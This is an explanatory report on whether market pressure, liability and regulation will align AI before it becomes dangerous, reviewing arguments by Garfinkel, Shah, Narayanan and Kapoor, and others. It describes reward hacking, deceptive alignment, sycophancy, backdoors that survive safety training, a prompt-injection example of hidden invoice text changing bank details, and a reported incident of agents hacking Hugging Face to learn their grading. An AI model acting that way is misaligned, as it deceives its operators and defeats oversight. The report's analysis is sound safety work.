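# Will commercial incentives solve AI alignment before AI becomes dangerous?

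## What is meant by alignment, danger and commercial pressure

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people they work for intend. Companies that sell AI have a business reason to work on it, since a customer who asks for one thing and gets another may stop paying. Some people conclude that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Others expect those incentives to fall short or to produce a solution too late. AI systems are becoming more powerful while developers are still learning to align them, so much of the dispute is about whether alignment will be good enough for powerful systems before unaligned ones can do great harm.

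An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents that help keep a company's books are already on sale. Workday's *Accounting Agent* helps prepare, reconcile and certify accounts, while human accountants set the rules and deal with exceptions. Suppose a company gives such an agent a little more authority each year. At first it drafts entries for a bookkeeper to approve. Later it pays suppliers, files tax returns and moves money between bank accounts. A fault that wasted an afternoon of the bookkeeper's time in the first year could empty an account in the fourth. The safe order is for the company selling the agent to find and repair such faults while the agent can only draft entries. The order is unsafe if the agent becomes able to get around payment controls before anyone can tell whether it would.

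Capability means what an AI system can do when it tries, whatever its goal. Most of the worry about danger concerns frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. The most extreme malfunction is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. In this report, a system is dangerous once it could do great harm if it were misaligned. How soon that point comes depends partly on where people use the system. Safety-critical systems,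 such as aircraft controls and power grids, can kill people or cause great damage if they fail. A company's ledger is not safety-critical, but developers build general models for many uses, and the model behind an accounts agent may also work in places where failure would do far more harm.

### Reliability, intent and harm to outsiders

This report uses the definition of alignment that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys someone apples, mistakenly believing they prefer apples to oranges, is still aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and often unclear what a person wants.

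A company choosing an AI agent to handle its accounts probably wants one that rarely fails, tries to do what the company wants, and does not harm anyone else. An agent can have one of these qualities without the others.

On the evidence so far, accounting agents are reliable only on easy work. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran nine frontier models on 160 bookkeeping tasks in ten simulated companies, each frozen at the end of a month. Accountants wrote the marking criteria, about 14 per task. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 per cent of the criteria on average, and no model got more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks wholly right in all eight attempts. Mercor, the company that built the benchmark, has since reported a top score of 71.5 per cent in *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, but on a changed set of 100 tasks, so the difference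 between the two scores does not measure progress. Mercor still concludes that frontier agents cannot reliably close the books.

Intent is harder to observe. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a failure in which a model notices a discrepancy early in the work but leaves it out of the final journal entry. Mercor counts this as a reasoning error, and it probably is, but an agent that had learned that tidy books please its reviewers would submit the same entry. An agent that lost track of the discrepancy is aligned but unreliable, whereas one that hid it to please reviewers is misaligned, and greater skill would only make the concealment harder to detect. A misaligned agent can also have a spotless record. If its only aim is to pass review, it will keep good books for as long as the review is thorough, and the company will have no reason to ask how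 it would behave without a reviewer.

An agent that is reliable and does what its user wants can still harm outsiders. If the user wants to hide income from the tax authority, the agent will hide it well. Misuse is therefore a separate danger from misalignment in Christiano's sense, and making an agent more faithful to its user can make some harms worse. Outsiders can also turn an agent against its user through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. For example, an attacker might use a line of white text on an invoice to instruct the agent to change a supplier's bank details.

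Sellers do not always say which of these qualities they mean. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page presents "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which is at least a sign that OpenAI thinks alignment helps to sell. Even a narrow idea of alignment covers several things that can move in different directions. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, treats each fault separately and asks how much effort a given training method needs to bring it under a fixed limit as models grow. Canale writes this burden as

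B = a × N^α

where N stands for the model's capability (in practice, often its size), and a and α are numbers to be measured for each fault. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model, and scale helps. If α is above 1, the burden outgrows the model.

In a pilot on one family of open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale estimated an α of about −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky dispositions that the models stated when asked. The estimate for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to put on either side of the line. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training removed it quickly when the trainers knew the trigger, but it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes when they did not. The experiments were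 small and used simple two-choice tests, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. Still, the results make it hard to answer the question about order with a single yes or no, because alignment could come early for one fault and late for another.

### How developers train a language model

Most of today's agents run on language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from a very large amount of text. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Developers then fine-tune it on selected examples and feedback, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares to teaching a student through practice. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model to give answers with high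 predicted ratings. In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts problems in mathematics, programming or office work, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from these later stages and from using more computing power when the model runs.

The later stages can also introduce reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used to train or judge it without doing the intended task. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) traces this to the difficulty of writing a measure that captures everything the designer wants, since a model trained hard on an imperfect measure will eventually exploit what the measure leaves out. When the measure is human approval, the model can exploit whatever raters fail to notice. Another survey, *Enhancing Large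 Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes research in which models trained on ratings became more persuasive, so that people accepted their wrong answers more often. A model trained on task scores may instead exploit a flaw in the scoring. In an experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with the answer leaked in the prompt. The model learned to copy the leaked answer and failed when the researchers removed or changed it.

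An accounts agent trained to make the books balance could do something similar by parking every unexplained difference in a temporary account. A careful accountant would find that, but deceptive alignment is a harder problem. The system behaves well while people are testing or watching it so that it can pursue other goals later, and passing more tests of the same kind therefore gives little reassurance. Developers publish their tests and the faults they know of in a system card, a report released with the model. How useful these reports are depends on whether models behave the same way outside the tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

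### What a company counts, and what it leaves out

A commercial incentive is the expected gain or loss in profit that leads a company to fix a fault or leave it. The loss can come from customers who leave, and it can also come from the law. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, work out what an accounting agent's mistakes would cost a company in Brazil. For errors such as wrongly claimed tax credits, they put the expected cost at

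p × 1.75 × v

where v is the amount at stake, p is the chance that the tax authority catches the error, and 1.75 stands for repaying the amount plus a 75 per cent penalty. Take R$40,000 of unpaid tax. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected cost is R$3,500; at 15 per cent it is R$10,500, and at 40 per cent R$28,000. Theodoro and Theodoro chose these chances by judgment, but the arithmetic is instructive. The size of the error is the same each time, and the reason to prevent it varies eightfold. Even at 40 per cent, a company that looked only at expected profit would gain by leaving the tax unpaid.

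The public bears the rest of that loss. Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality, and neither the buyer nor the seller has reason to take it into account. Penalties and lawsuits make the company pay for some of the harm, and on one view in this debate, safety depends on them.

An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of one that is only useful. If the maker of the accounts agent has a person approve every payment, the resulting delay is an alignment tax. An alignment windfall is a step that makes a system both more aligned and more profitable in the short run. Training on human ratings was an early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that this training made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase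 in size did, and that its cost was modest compared with pretraining.

The same alignment step can worsen one model's performance and improve another's. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from Anthropic, tested models with and without an opening text that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On one set of tests, the text made smaller models do worse but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters do better. On another test, it slightly reduced performance at every size. These results are old for this field, and the gain they show is mostly in helpfulness, which customers notice at once. Companies would need some other financial reason to fix a fault that customers cannot see.

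Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI models for its own work, often before any customer has them. For example, a developer might have a new model write the code for training the next one. The developer still wants the model to work and may quickly notice if it does not, but there are no outside customers who can compare it with a rival's product and switch.

### Three meanings of "alignment by default"

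People who expect alignment without special effort often say that it will come "by default". In 2026 a contributor to an online forum split this idea into three claims. The strongest is that ordinary techniques are enough, so developers who label data as well as they can, then train and deploy models in the usual way, will get aligned systems. A weaker claim is that ordinary markets are enough, because even if the usual techniques fail, companies competing to sell useful and reliable products will find better ones. The weakest is that ordinary government is enough, because familiar tools such as liability law, safety standards and audits will fix the problems that markets don't.

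The contributor gave rough credences of 15 per cent to techniques, 30 per cent to markets if techniques fall short, 20 per cent to government if markets fall short, and 35 per cent to the need for something more unusual. These are one person's guesses, not calculations, and the wording is ambiguous. The four figures add up to 100, which suggests shares of a whole: 15 per cent for techniques alone, 45 with markets added, and 65 with government added. If the first three were true conditional probabilities, they would leave about 48 per cent for something unusual, not 35. A reader of the post raised a more basic doubt about why customers' preferences should contribute twice as much as ordinary techniques, when the researchers applying those techniques already have a strong reason not to build something that kills them.

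The split still helps classify the views in this debate. People who hold that useful products cannot be built without alignment rely on markets. They argue that nobody will buy a house-cleaning robot that might hurt the family, or an accounts agent that might empty the account, so sellers must solve alignment first. People who think markets produce safety only under liability and regulation are making a claim about ordinary government.

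The view that capabilities can advance faster than alignment fits the scheme less neatly, because the three claims are about what is sufficient, not about timing. Someone who holds this view can accept that techniques, markets and governments would each improve alignment, and even that together they would eventually solve it, but still doubt that they would do so before a dangerous system exists.

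## The view that useful products cannot be built without alignment

Alignment can come too late only if AI capabilities can get ahead of it. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in a 2020 podcast interview that they mostly cannot, because nobody can make a very useful AI system without solving much of the alignment problem.

Garfinkel argued that developers give a system its goals and its abilities in one intertwined process, and that a system with a badly chosen goal will usually fail at the job they wanted it for. This was a reply to an older picture of AI risk, in which a developer first builds a powerful intelligence and then separately gives it a goal. On that picture, the developer could do the first job well and get the second disastrously wrong.

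### The robot and the city planner

Garfinkel's example is a house-cleaning robot that a company trains by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for removing dust. Cushions hold a lot of dust, so the robot learns to rip them open, and more training on the same reward would only make it do so faster. The reward leaves out nearly everything else a householder wants from a cleaner, such as a tidy room and unbroken furniture, and nobody could list all of those wishes.

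Nobody would deploy that robot. To make one it can sell, the company needs a way for the machine to learn people's preferences from their feedback, for example by asking them which of two attempts at cleaning a room they like better. Learning from human feedback is an alignment technique, so the company cannot build a useful robot until the technique works.

People who worry about AI often describe alignment research as a race to finish before somebody builds a very capable system. Garfinkel argues that if alignment techniques are a bottleneck on useful systems, the research has no independent deadline, because a five-year delay in the research would also delay those systems by five years.

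Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on AI safety, had made a related point in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He said that most of the classic arguments for AI risk assume an intelligence that will pursue whatever goal someone plugs into it. Current training methods seemed to him to produce a bundle of rules of thumb that tend to earn reward, with no separate place for the goal. Shah did not treat this as proof of safety. He expected that a very capable system would probably search for ways to reach aims of its own, and he accepted that its skills might carry over to new situations while its aims did not, even if both had developed together in training. He compared this to humans, whom evolution selected for reproducing and who then used their intelligence to pursue other things.

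The robot is also a favourable example, because anyone can see a ripped cushion. Garfinkel went on to consider an AI city planner, whose faults are harder to see. If such a planner laid out roads, housing and drains for the next thirty years, residents could say whether they liked the drawings, but they might not find out for a decade that the new estate floods, or that the system had learned to produce drawings that planning committees approve. Human feedback still helps, but it comes slowly and rewards only what people can judge, so a city could adopt a bad planner in good faith.

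Garfinkel conceded that this leaves room for an "unhappy valley", in which alignment techniques are good enough for people to deploy a system but not good enough to make it safe. A company would quickly drop an accounting agent that emptied its bank account in the first week, but it could go on using one that kept excellent books only while somebody reviewed them. The cushion argument explains why companies would fix the first problem, but it gives them much less reason to fix the second, because they are responding to failures they can see. A lot therefore depends on whether the methods that remove obvious faults also remove hidden ones.

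The argument also requires the fault to hurt the person who is paying, as when a robot damages its owner's cushions. One listener objected that many AI products are different because a system that recommends videos or places advertisements may earn its developer more by overriding its users' wishes. Market pressure could still align such a system, but with the company that profits from it.

### Why some researchers expected early warnings

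AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Shah, Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Adam Gleave because they were optimistic that AI safety would be solved by default. Shah summarised the conversations in 2020. The four put less weight on products than Garfinkel did. They doubted that AI would advance in sudden leaps, so they expected evidence of trouble to appear early enough to act on, and they thought that ordinary AI researchers would do so.

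Shah expected AI systems to fail in small ways before any could fail catastrophically. He also thought developers would be careful, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI and human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He was less worried than most of his colleagues that a race would change this. A country that threatens nuclear war hopes to hurt only the other side, but a developer that loses control of an AI system is among the victims.

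Shah expected developers to fix the cause of a fault instead of patching over it, though he knew that several people would disagree. He pointed to fairness, where a great deal of research followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He added that companies had kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is good evidence that researchers respond to a known problem, but it gives little reason to expect companies to hold a product back until the research succeeds, as they would need to do with a system that could cause great harm.

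Shah also thought that if AI caused human extinction, it would almost certainly do so through deception, and that it would be very surprising if no milder case had come to light first. An interviewer suggested that researchers might mistake such a case for an ordinary error, and Shah had no particular argument against this. The accounting model that left a discrepancy out of its final journal entry shows why the worry is reasonable.

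Shah estimated a chance of about 90 per cent, after first saying "80 to 90", that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already concerned about the long-term future made no additional effort. The estimate leaves out misuse, as well as a future in which people slowly hand over the economy to machines that never deceive them. It also assumes gradual progress, by which he meant that there would be enough steps along the way to correct mistakes, even if the steps were quick. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah guessed that the chance of doom would be around 70 per cent, perhaps more. Since his overall estimate leaves a risk of about 10 per cent, the two figures imply that he gave such a jump at most about one chance in seven (0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1).

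Christiano reached a similar figure by different reasoning. He estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10 per cent, because any one of several things could prevent disaster: the problem might not exist, a little effort might be enough to handle it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. Gleave gave about a 10 per cent chance that alignment is so hard that only a design based on mathematical principles would be safe, and said he would worry more if an arms race developed. None of these estimates comes from a model or a data set, and they are most useful as a record of what would change each person's mind.

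By December 2025, when he spoke to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Shah had a closer view of how companies behave, as head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can). He still saw no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, though he found it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. He still expected capabilities to grow smoothly for a given amount of computing power and labour. But he thought that a model's tendency to misbehave could change considerably from one version to the next, because small changes in the later stages of training can have large effects. That weakens the case for expecting early warnings, since a model's good behaviour is limited evidence of how its successor will behave, even when the successor is only slightly more capable.

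Shah also told Wiblin that Gemini, Google's main model, has to follow instructions, handle many languages, run fast and meet perhaps a hundred such requirements at once, all in a single model. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly interfere with several of these requirements, so developers can make only a few safety changes at a time. They can adjust filters outside the model more quickly, but filters do not solve every problem. This is an example of the entanglement Garfinkel describes. It gives a company reason to do the alignment work that its product needs, but also to be wary of any further safety work that might damage the product.

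### Hanson on clever agents

Economists have long studied the agency problem, which arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and whom the principal cannot fully watch. Owners face it with managers, and clients with lawyers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson used this research to argue against a scenario of Christiano's, which he read as a claim that the agency problem becomes disastrous when the agent is a very intelligent machine. Hanson said he knew of nothing in the research showing that the problem is worse when agents are smart. Shah summarized this as the claim that losses from agency problems tend to be bounded, meaning that the principal can lose only so much, even to a cleverer agent.

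This makes some everyday sense. Most people who hire a lawyer know far less law than the lawyer does, and their usual risk is being overcharged. But the client can dismiss the lawyer, other lawyers can check the work, and a court can punish fraud. An AI system capable enough to get around all of these safeguards would be a different kind of agent. Shah said the claim seemed "crazy" to him if it covered perfectly rational agents. He asked for papers supporting it and noted that he and others had searched and not found many.

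*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, then reviewed this research. Hanson had taken Christiano's scenario to imply enormous agency rents, the extra gains an agent can extract because the principal cannot supervise it perfectly. Carlier and Davidson concluded that it did not, because the scenario's large losses fall outside the principal-agent relationship, where this research cannot measure them. They also found that economists' models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and that the models' results are fragile. Hanson was therefore right that the research does not predict disaster, but it offers little reassurance about machines smarter than the people supervising them.

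Hanson's second reason for calm was that he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war, and thought that useful safety work usually starts from a concrete design. Concrete designs now exist and companies sell them, so by Hanson's reasoning the present is a much better time for safety work than 2019 was.

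### What InstructGPT showed

The history of language models includes a case similar to the house-cleaning robot. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next words of text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes an example picked to illustrate the difference. The prompt was a request in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT, the version trained on feedback, wrote the story.

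To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and to rank answers from models. It used about 13,000 prompts for the written answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors then judged answers to requests from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

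For the largest model, the extra training took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a measure of computing work), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Jan Leike, one of the project's two leaders, later put the full cost, including engineers, researchers and contractors, at between 5 and 20 per cent of the total. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training. They warned that companies might not adopt an alignment technique that greatly reduced performance.

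This partly supports Garfinkel, because a technique from alignment research had made a more useful product at modest cost. But the experiment measured the preferences of paid raters, not whether customers would refuse an unaligned model. Customers were already sending requests to GPT-3, the unaligned model, so in this case alignment improved the product but wasn't strictly necessary to attract users.

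The small model's win also did not mean that it was more capable, or better in every respect. It did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT models usually followed harmful instructions, and they produced more abusive text than GPT-3 when asked for it, as one would expect from training that put helpfulness to the user first. The researchers pointed out that they had aligned the models with their contractors, themselves and OpenAI's customers, and that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. They added that work on current models does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

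### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's leaders make a similar argument based on the company's sales. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In an interview for *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), chief executive Dario Amodei described "synergies" between safety research and models that appeal to businesses, which "value trust and reliability". Kate Jensen, a former head of sales who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said that many customers choose Claude because it does what they ask. Amodei also argued that selling to businesses gives a company better incentives than selling to consumers, where dependence on advertising rewards products that people find hard to stop using.

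Some buyers agree. A manager at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, particularly in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Anthropic also told investors that it had earned $3.1 billion from companies building on its models, compared with OpenAI's $2.9 billion. But Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to better performance on their tasks, especially programming, and the design company Figma chose Claude for one product because its code was good. Sales figures cannot show whether security or performance explains Claude's success. Jensen's test of whether a model does what the customer asked measures both skill and intent, and a model can pass because of either.

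Amodei has also said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work, which he believed exceeded that of other companies, made this harder (Fortune, 2026). Both of his statements can be true, because some safety work helps sell the model and some is a cost that competitors can avoid.

Advocates of alignment windfalls want to move as much work as possible from the second kind to the first. One of their examples is Elicit, a company whose AI research assistant splits a research question into small steps that a person can check. Its customers pay for this because they stake their reputations on the answers. Another example is software for inspecting how a model reaches its results, which helps developers find ordinary bugs and might also expose deception. Advocates accept that companies will not find every windfall on their own. Young companies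 look for gains within months and keep their discoveries secret, so researchers may have to find and publicise the methods.

This view is harder to defend for faults that never appear in everyday work, because a company gains little in the short run by looking for behaviour that occurs only in rare conditions. In one online exchange, a defender of the commercial argument replied that the largest revenues will come from agents that automate office work, and that businesses buying them will need protection even from an agent that schemes against them. A critic thought it quite unlikely that research on scheming would be as profitable as making a model cheaper or more capable. They disagreed about what buyers can detect and will pay to prevent, and sales of today's assistants do not settle that question.

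### What should happen if the argument is right

If useful products cannot be built without alignment, we would expect buyers to withhold important work from agents with serious known faults, especially work in which a mistake could kill someone or empty a bank account, and to give an agent more authority as its developer fixes those faults. Cautious use of a flawed agent on harmless tasks would fit this view well, but wide use in dangerous work would be strong evidence against it, unless buyers had good reason to think that other safeguards would contain the damage.

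Between products of similar ability and price, the better aligned one should gain customers. Its developer should also fix the causes of faults, so that the faults do not return in a slightly different form in the next model. As models become able to do more damage, their misbehavior should become rare enough to compensate. A model that can do ten times the harm when it goes wrong would need to go wrong less than a tenth as often for the expected harm to fall.

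Both Garfinkel and people who think that markets reward only the appearance of alignment expect the faults that customers complain about to decline. The more telling evidence therefore concerns faults that customers cannot see, such as a tendency to behave differently when nobody is checking. If those also become rarer as developers improve their products, the unhappy valley is probably narrow, but if they persist while sales grow, companies are already in it.

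## The view that markets need liability and regulation to produce safety

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor trust companies less than Garfinkel does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agree that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be good business. But they think companies neglect safety when somebody else pays for the accidents, and that laws are needed to stop them. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity, and they expect it to transform the economy over several decades.

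Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to the bottom in safety are extremely common. Steamboat companies had one in the nineteenth century, as did mining, meatpacking, garment-making and aviation by the early twentieth. The companies could leave passengers and workers to bear the losses from accidents, and these people had little way of judging beforehand whether a boiler or mine was safe. Regulation ended these races by making the companies bear the losses, through inspections, liability or certificates that showed buyers what they were getting. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same remedies to work for AI, industry by industry. But safety laws have often followed disasters. A country can survive a boiler explosion and legislate afterwards, so the precedent is reassuring only if the first serious AI accidents also leave time to respond.

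### When the company has to pay

Liability is the most direct way to return the cost to the company. American courts often judge negligence by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the maker of an accounts agent could spend $50,000 a year on a check that removes a 1 per cent chance of the agent wrongly taking $20 million from other firms. The expected loss is $200,000, so it would be negligent to leave out the check. But as with the tax penalties in Brazil, the maker's own calculation depends on how often it would have to pay. If the victims could trace the loss to the agent only one time in ten, the expected bill would be $20,000, and the maker would save money by doing without the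 check. The incentive also weakens when the loss exceeds everything the company owns, because it cannot pay more than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a company might be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, since civilisation could collapse with it. They propose preventing such concentration of power and building resilience, which is a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They also accept that liability has limits, because it is often uncertain who caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

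They think market discipline works well in transport. When a self-driving car hits someone, the harm is fairly easy to trace to the product, the company's reputation suffers at once, and a regulator can revoke its licence. They read the records of Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla as evidence that safer companies do better.

They contrast transport with social media. The systems that choose what people see in their feeds are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. But it is extremely hard to attribute a teenager's unhappiness or a country's political anger to one company's feed, and researchers still disagree about the effects. Meanwhile, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations. Market forces did not align the companies' revenue with the public good, and regulators were slow to act. Transport has also had much longer to develop standards. That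 work has taken more than a century, and in the early decades of the car people did not think of safety as the manufacturer's job.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An AI bookkeeping agent that empties a bank account is more like a car defect, because the owner notices and the bank has a record, while an assistant that flatters its user into a series of bad decisions is more like social media. Liability would then do much more to fix the first fault than the second, even if the second did more harm in total.

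### Small jobs before large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to restrain unsafe AI before any accident happens. They argue that organisations will not trust a system with consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might take this literally and ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. They therefore doubt the well-known thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. In their view, such a system would have failed in some minor job long before anyone gave it that much power.

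They see this caution in the way organisations already use AI. In earlier work, they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, largely, they think, because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. For example, a tool from the company Epic predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its developers trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help to spot a case the doctor has missed. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. This is a good reason for caution, but it also shows hospitals using a tool for dangerous work before it was ready.

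Deceptive systems are a harder case for this argument, because they would do small jobs well in order to get large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI helps them detect deception. If a deceptive model goes undetected, defences outside the model, such as financial controls and secure computer systems, can still limit the damage.

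Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and research could help to find out. They put it in the same class as the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course to do so. A 10 per cent forecast of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle it. A risk can be speculative in this sense and still be large. The comparison with the asteroid is also a little generous, because observing an asteroid does not change its path, whereas a deceptive model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

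Their confidence rests more on control than on alignment. Control means restricting and monitoring a system so that it cannot do much harm, whatever it is trying to do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, it matters much less whether alignment comes before dangerous capabilities. For example, a company could use a misaligned accounting agent fairly safely by capping the payments it can make and auditing its work.

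### Aschenbrenner and Barnett on public alarm

Garfinkel had argued that an unaligned system would not be useful enough to sell. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, went further, predicting that even a very useful one would be impossible to deploy, because society would not accept a system with, say, a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Alignment would then hold up deployment even after developers had met every other requirement, and the solution would have to be clear enough for broad agreement that it worked.

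Aschenbrenner expected society to respond to AI much as it had to covid. In February 2020 the public hardly seemed to be paying attention, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He predicted that the response to AI would also be clumsy and intense, with pressure from the press, employees, company boards and the national security establishment. Even if there were only a 50 per cent chance of this blocking a product, he argued, a convincing alignment method would be worth a great deal to the company that had one. He did not think companies were on course to find one, because their methods relied on people to judge a model's behaviour, and people cannot reliably judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to understand.

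The effect of regulation depends a lot on whether developers must prove that a model is safe or officials must prove that it is dangerous. Drug companies must show that a drug is safe before they can sell it. Under a similar rule for AI, doubt about a model's alignment would keep it off the market. If officials had to prove danger, the developer could go ahead despite that doubt.

Later in 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that many stories about AI risk wrongly assume that humanity won't pay attention. In one such story, a medical AI model hacks a large computing cluster and the public forgets about it as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Barnett thought people would be much more alarmed by harm from a new and poorly understood technology. Governments had already begun to act while AI was still fairly harmless. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety,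 for example, and Britain had held an international summit.

Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a realistic simulation or search its internal workings for hidden motives. A sceptic expected that a deceptive model could fool any test regulators adopted. Barnett replied that if deception proved very hard to catch, evidence would accumulate and regulators would adapt. He was more worried about badly designed rules, such as the 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break a digital lock even when the copying was lawful.

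### What governments had done by late 2026

A 2026 incident tested these predictions. Hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the public reaction to this and similar incidents was fierce even though the harm was relatively small. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, including California and Florida, had opened inquiries into the incident.

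Barnett was therefore right that people would not ignore such an event, though it is less certain that their attention would last. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) thinks that safety fears have taken over public debate about AI at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments.

Lawmakers had done less than the investigators. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, link policymakers' growing interest in loss of control to several legal frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and a US Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Neither the EU nor the Californian law requires developers to show that a general model is aligned before selling it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which was one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence.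 Barnett's forecast about deception runs until 2035 and could still come true, but the revocation shows that rules can loosen as capabilities grow, which he had not expected.

Aschenbrenner's prediction has fared worse so far. He was right about the alarm, but the inquiries began after the harm, and they do not require developers to prove anything before their next release. A barrier at the point of sale would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were still in testing. Political leaders also disagree about how to respond. Sinha reports that in the same month that safety fears dominated public debate, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted in 2025 that a government might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad. They saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting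 AI, and Trump's speech alone does not prove them wrong.

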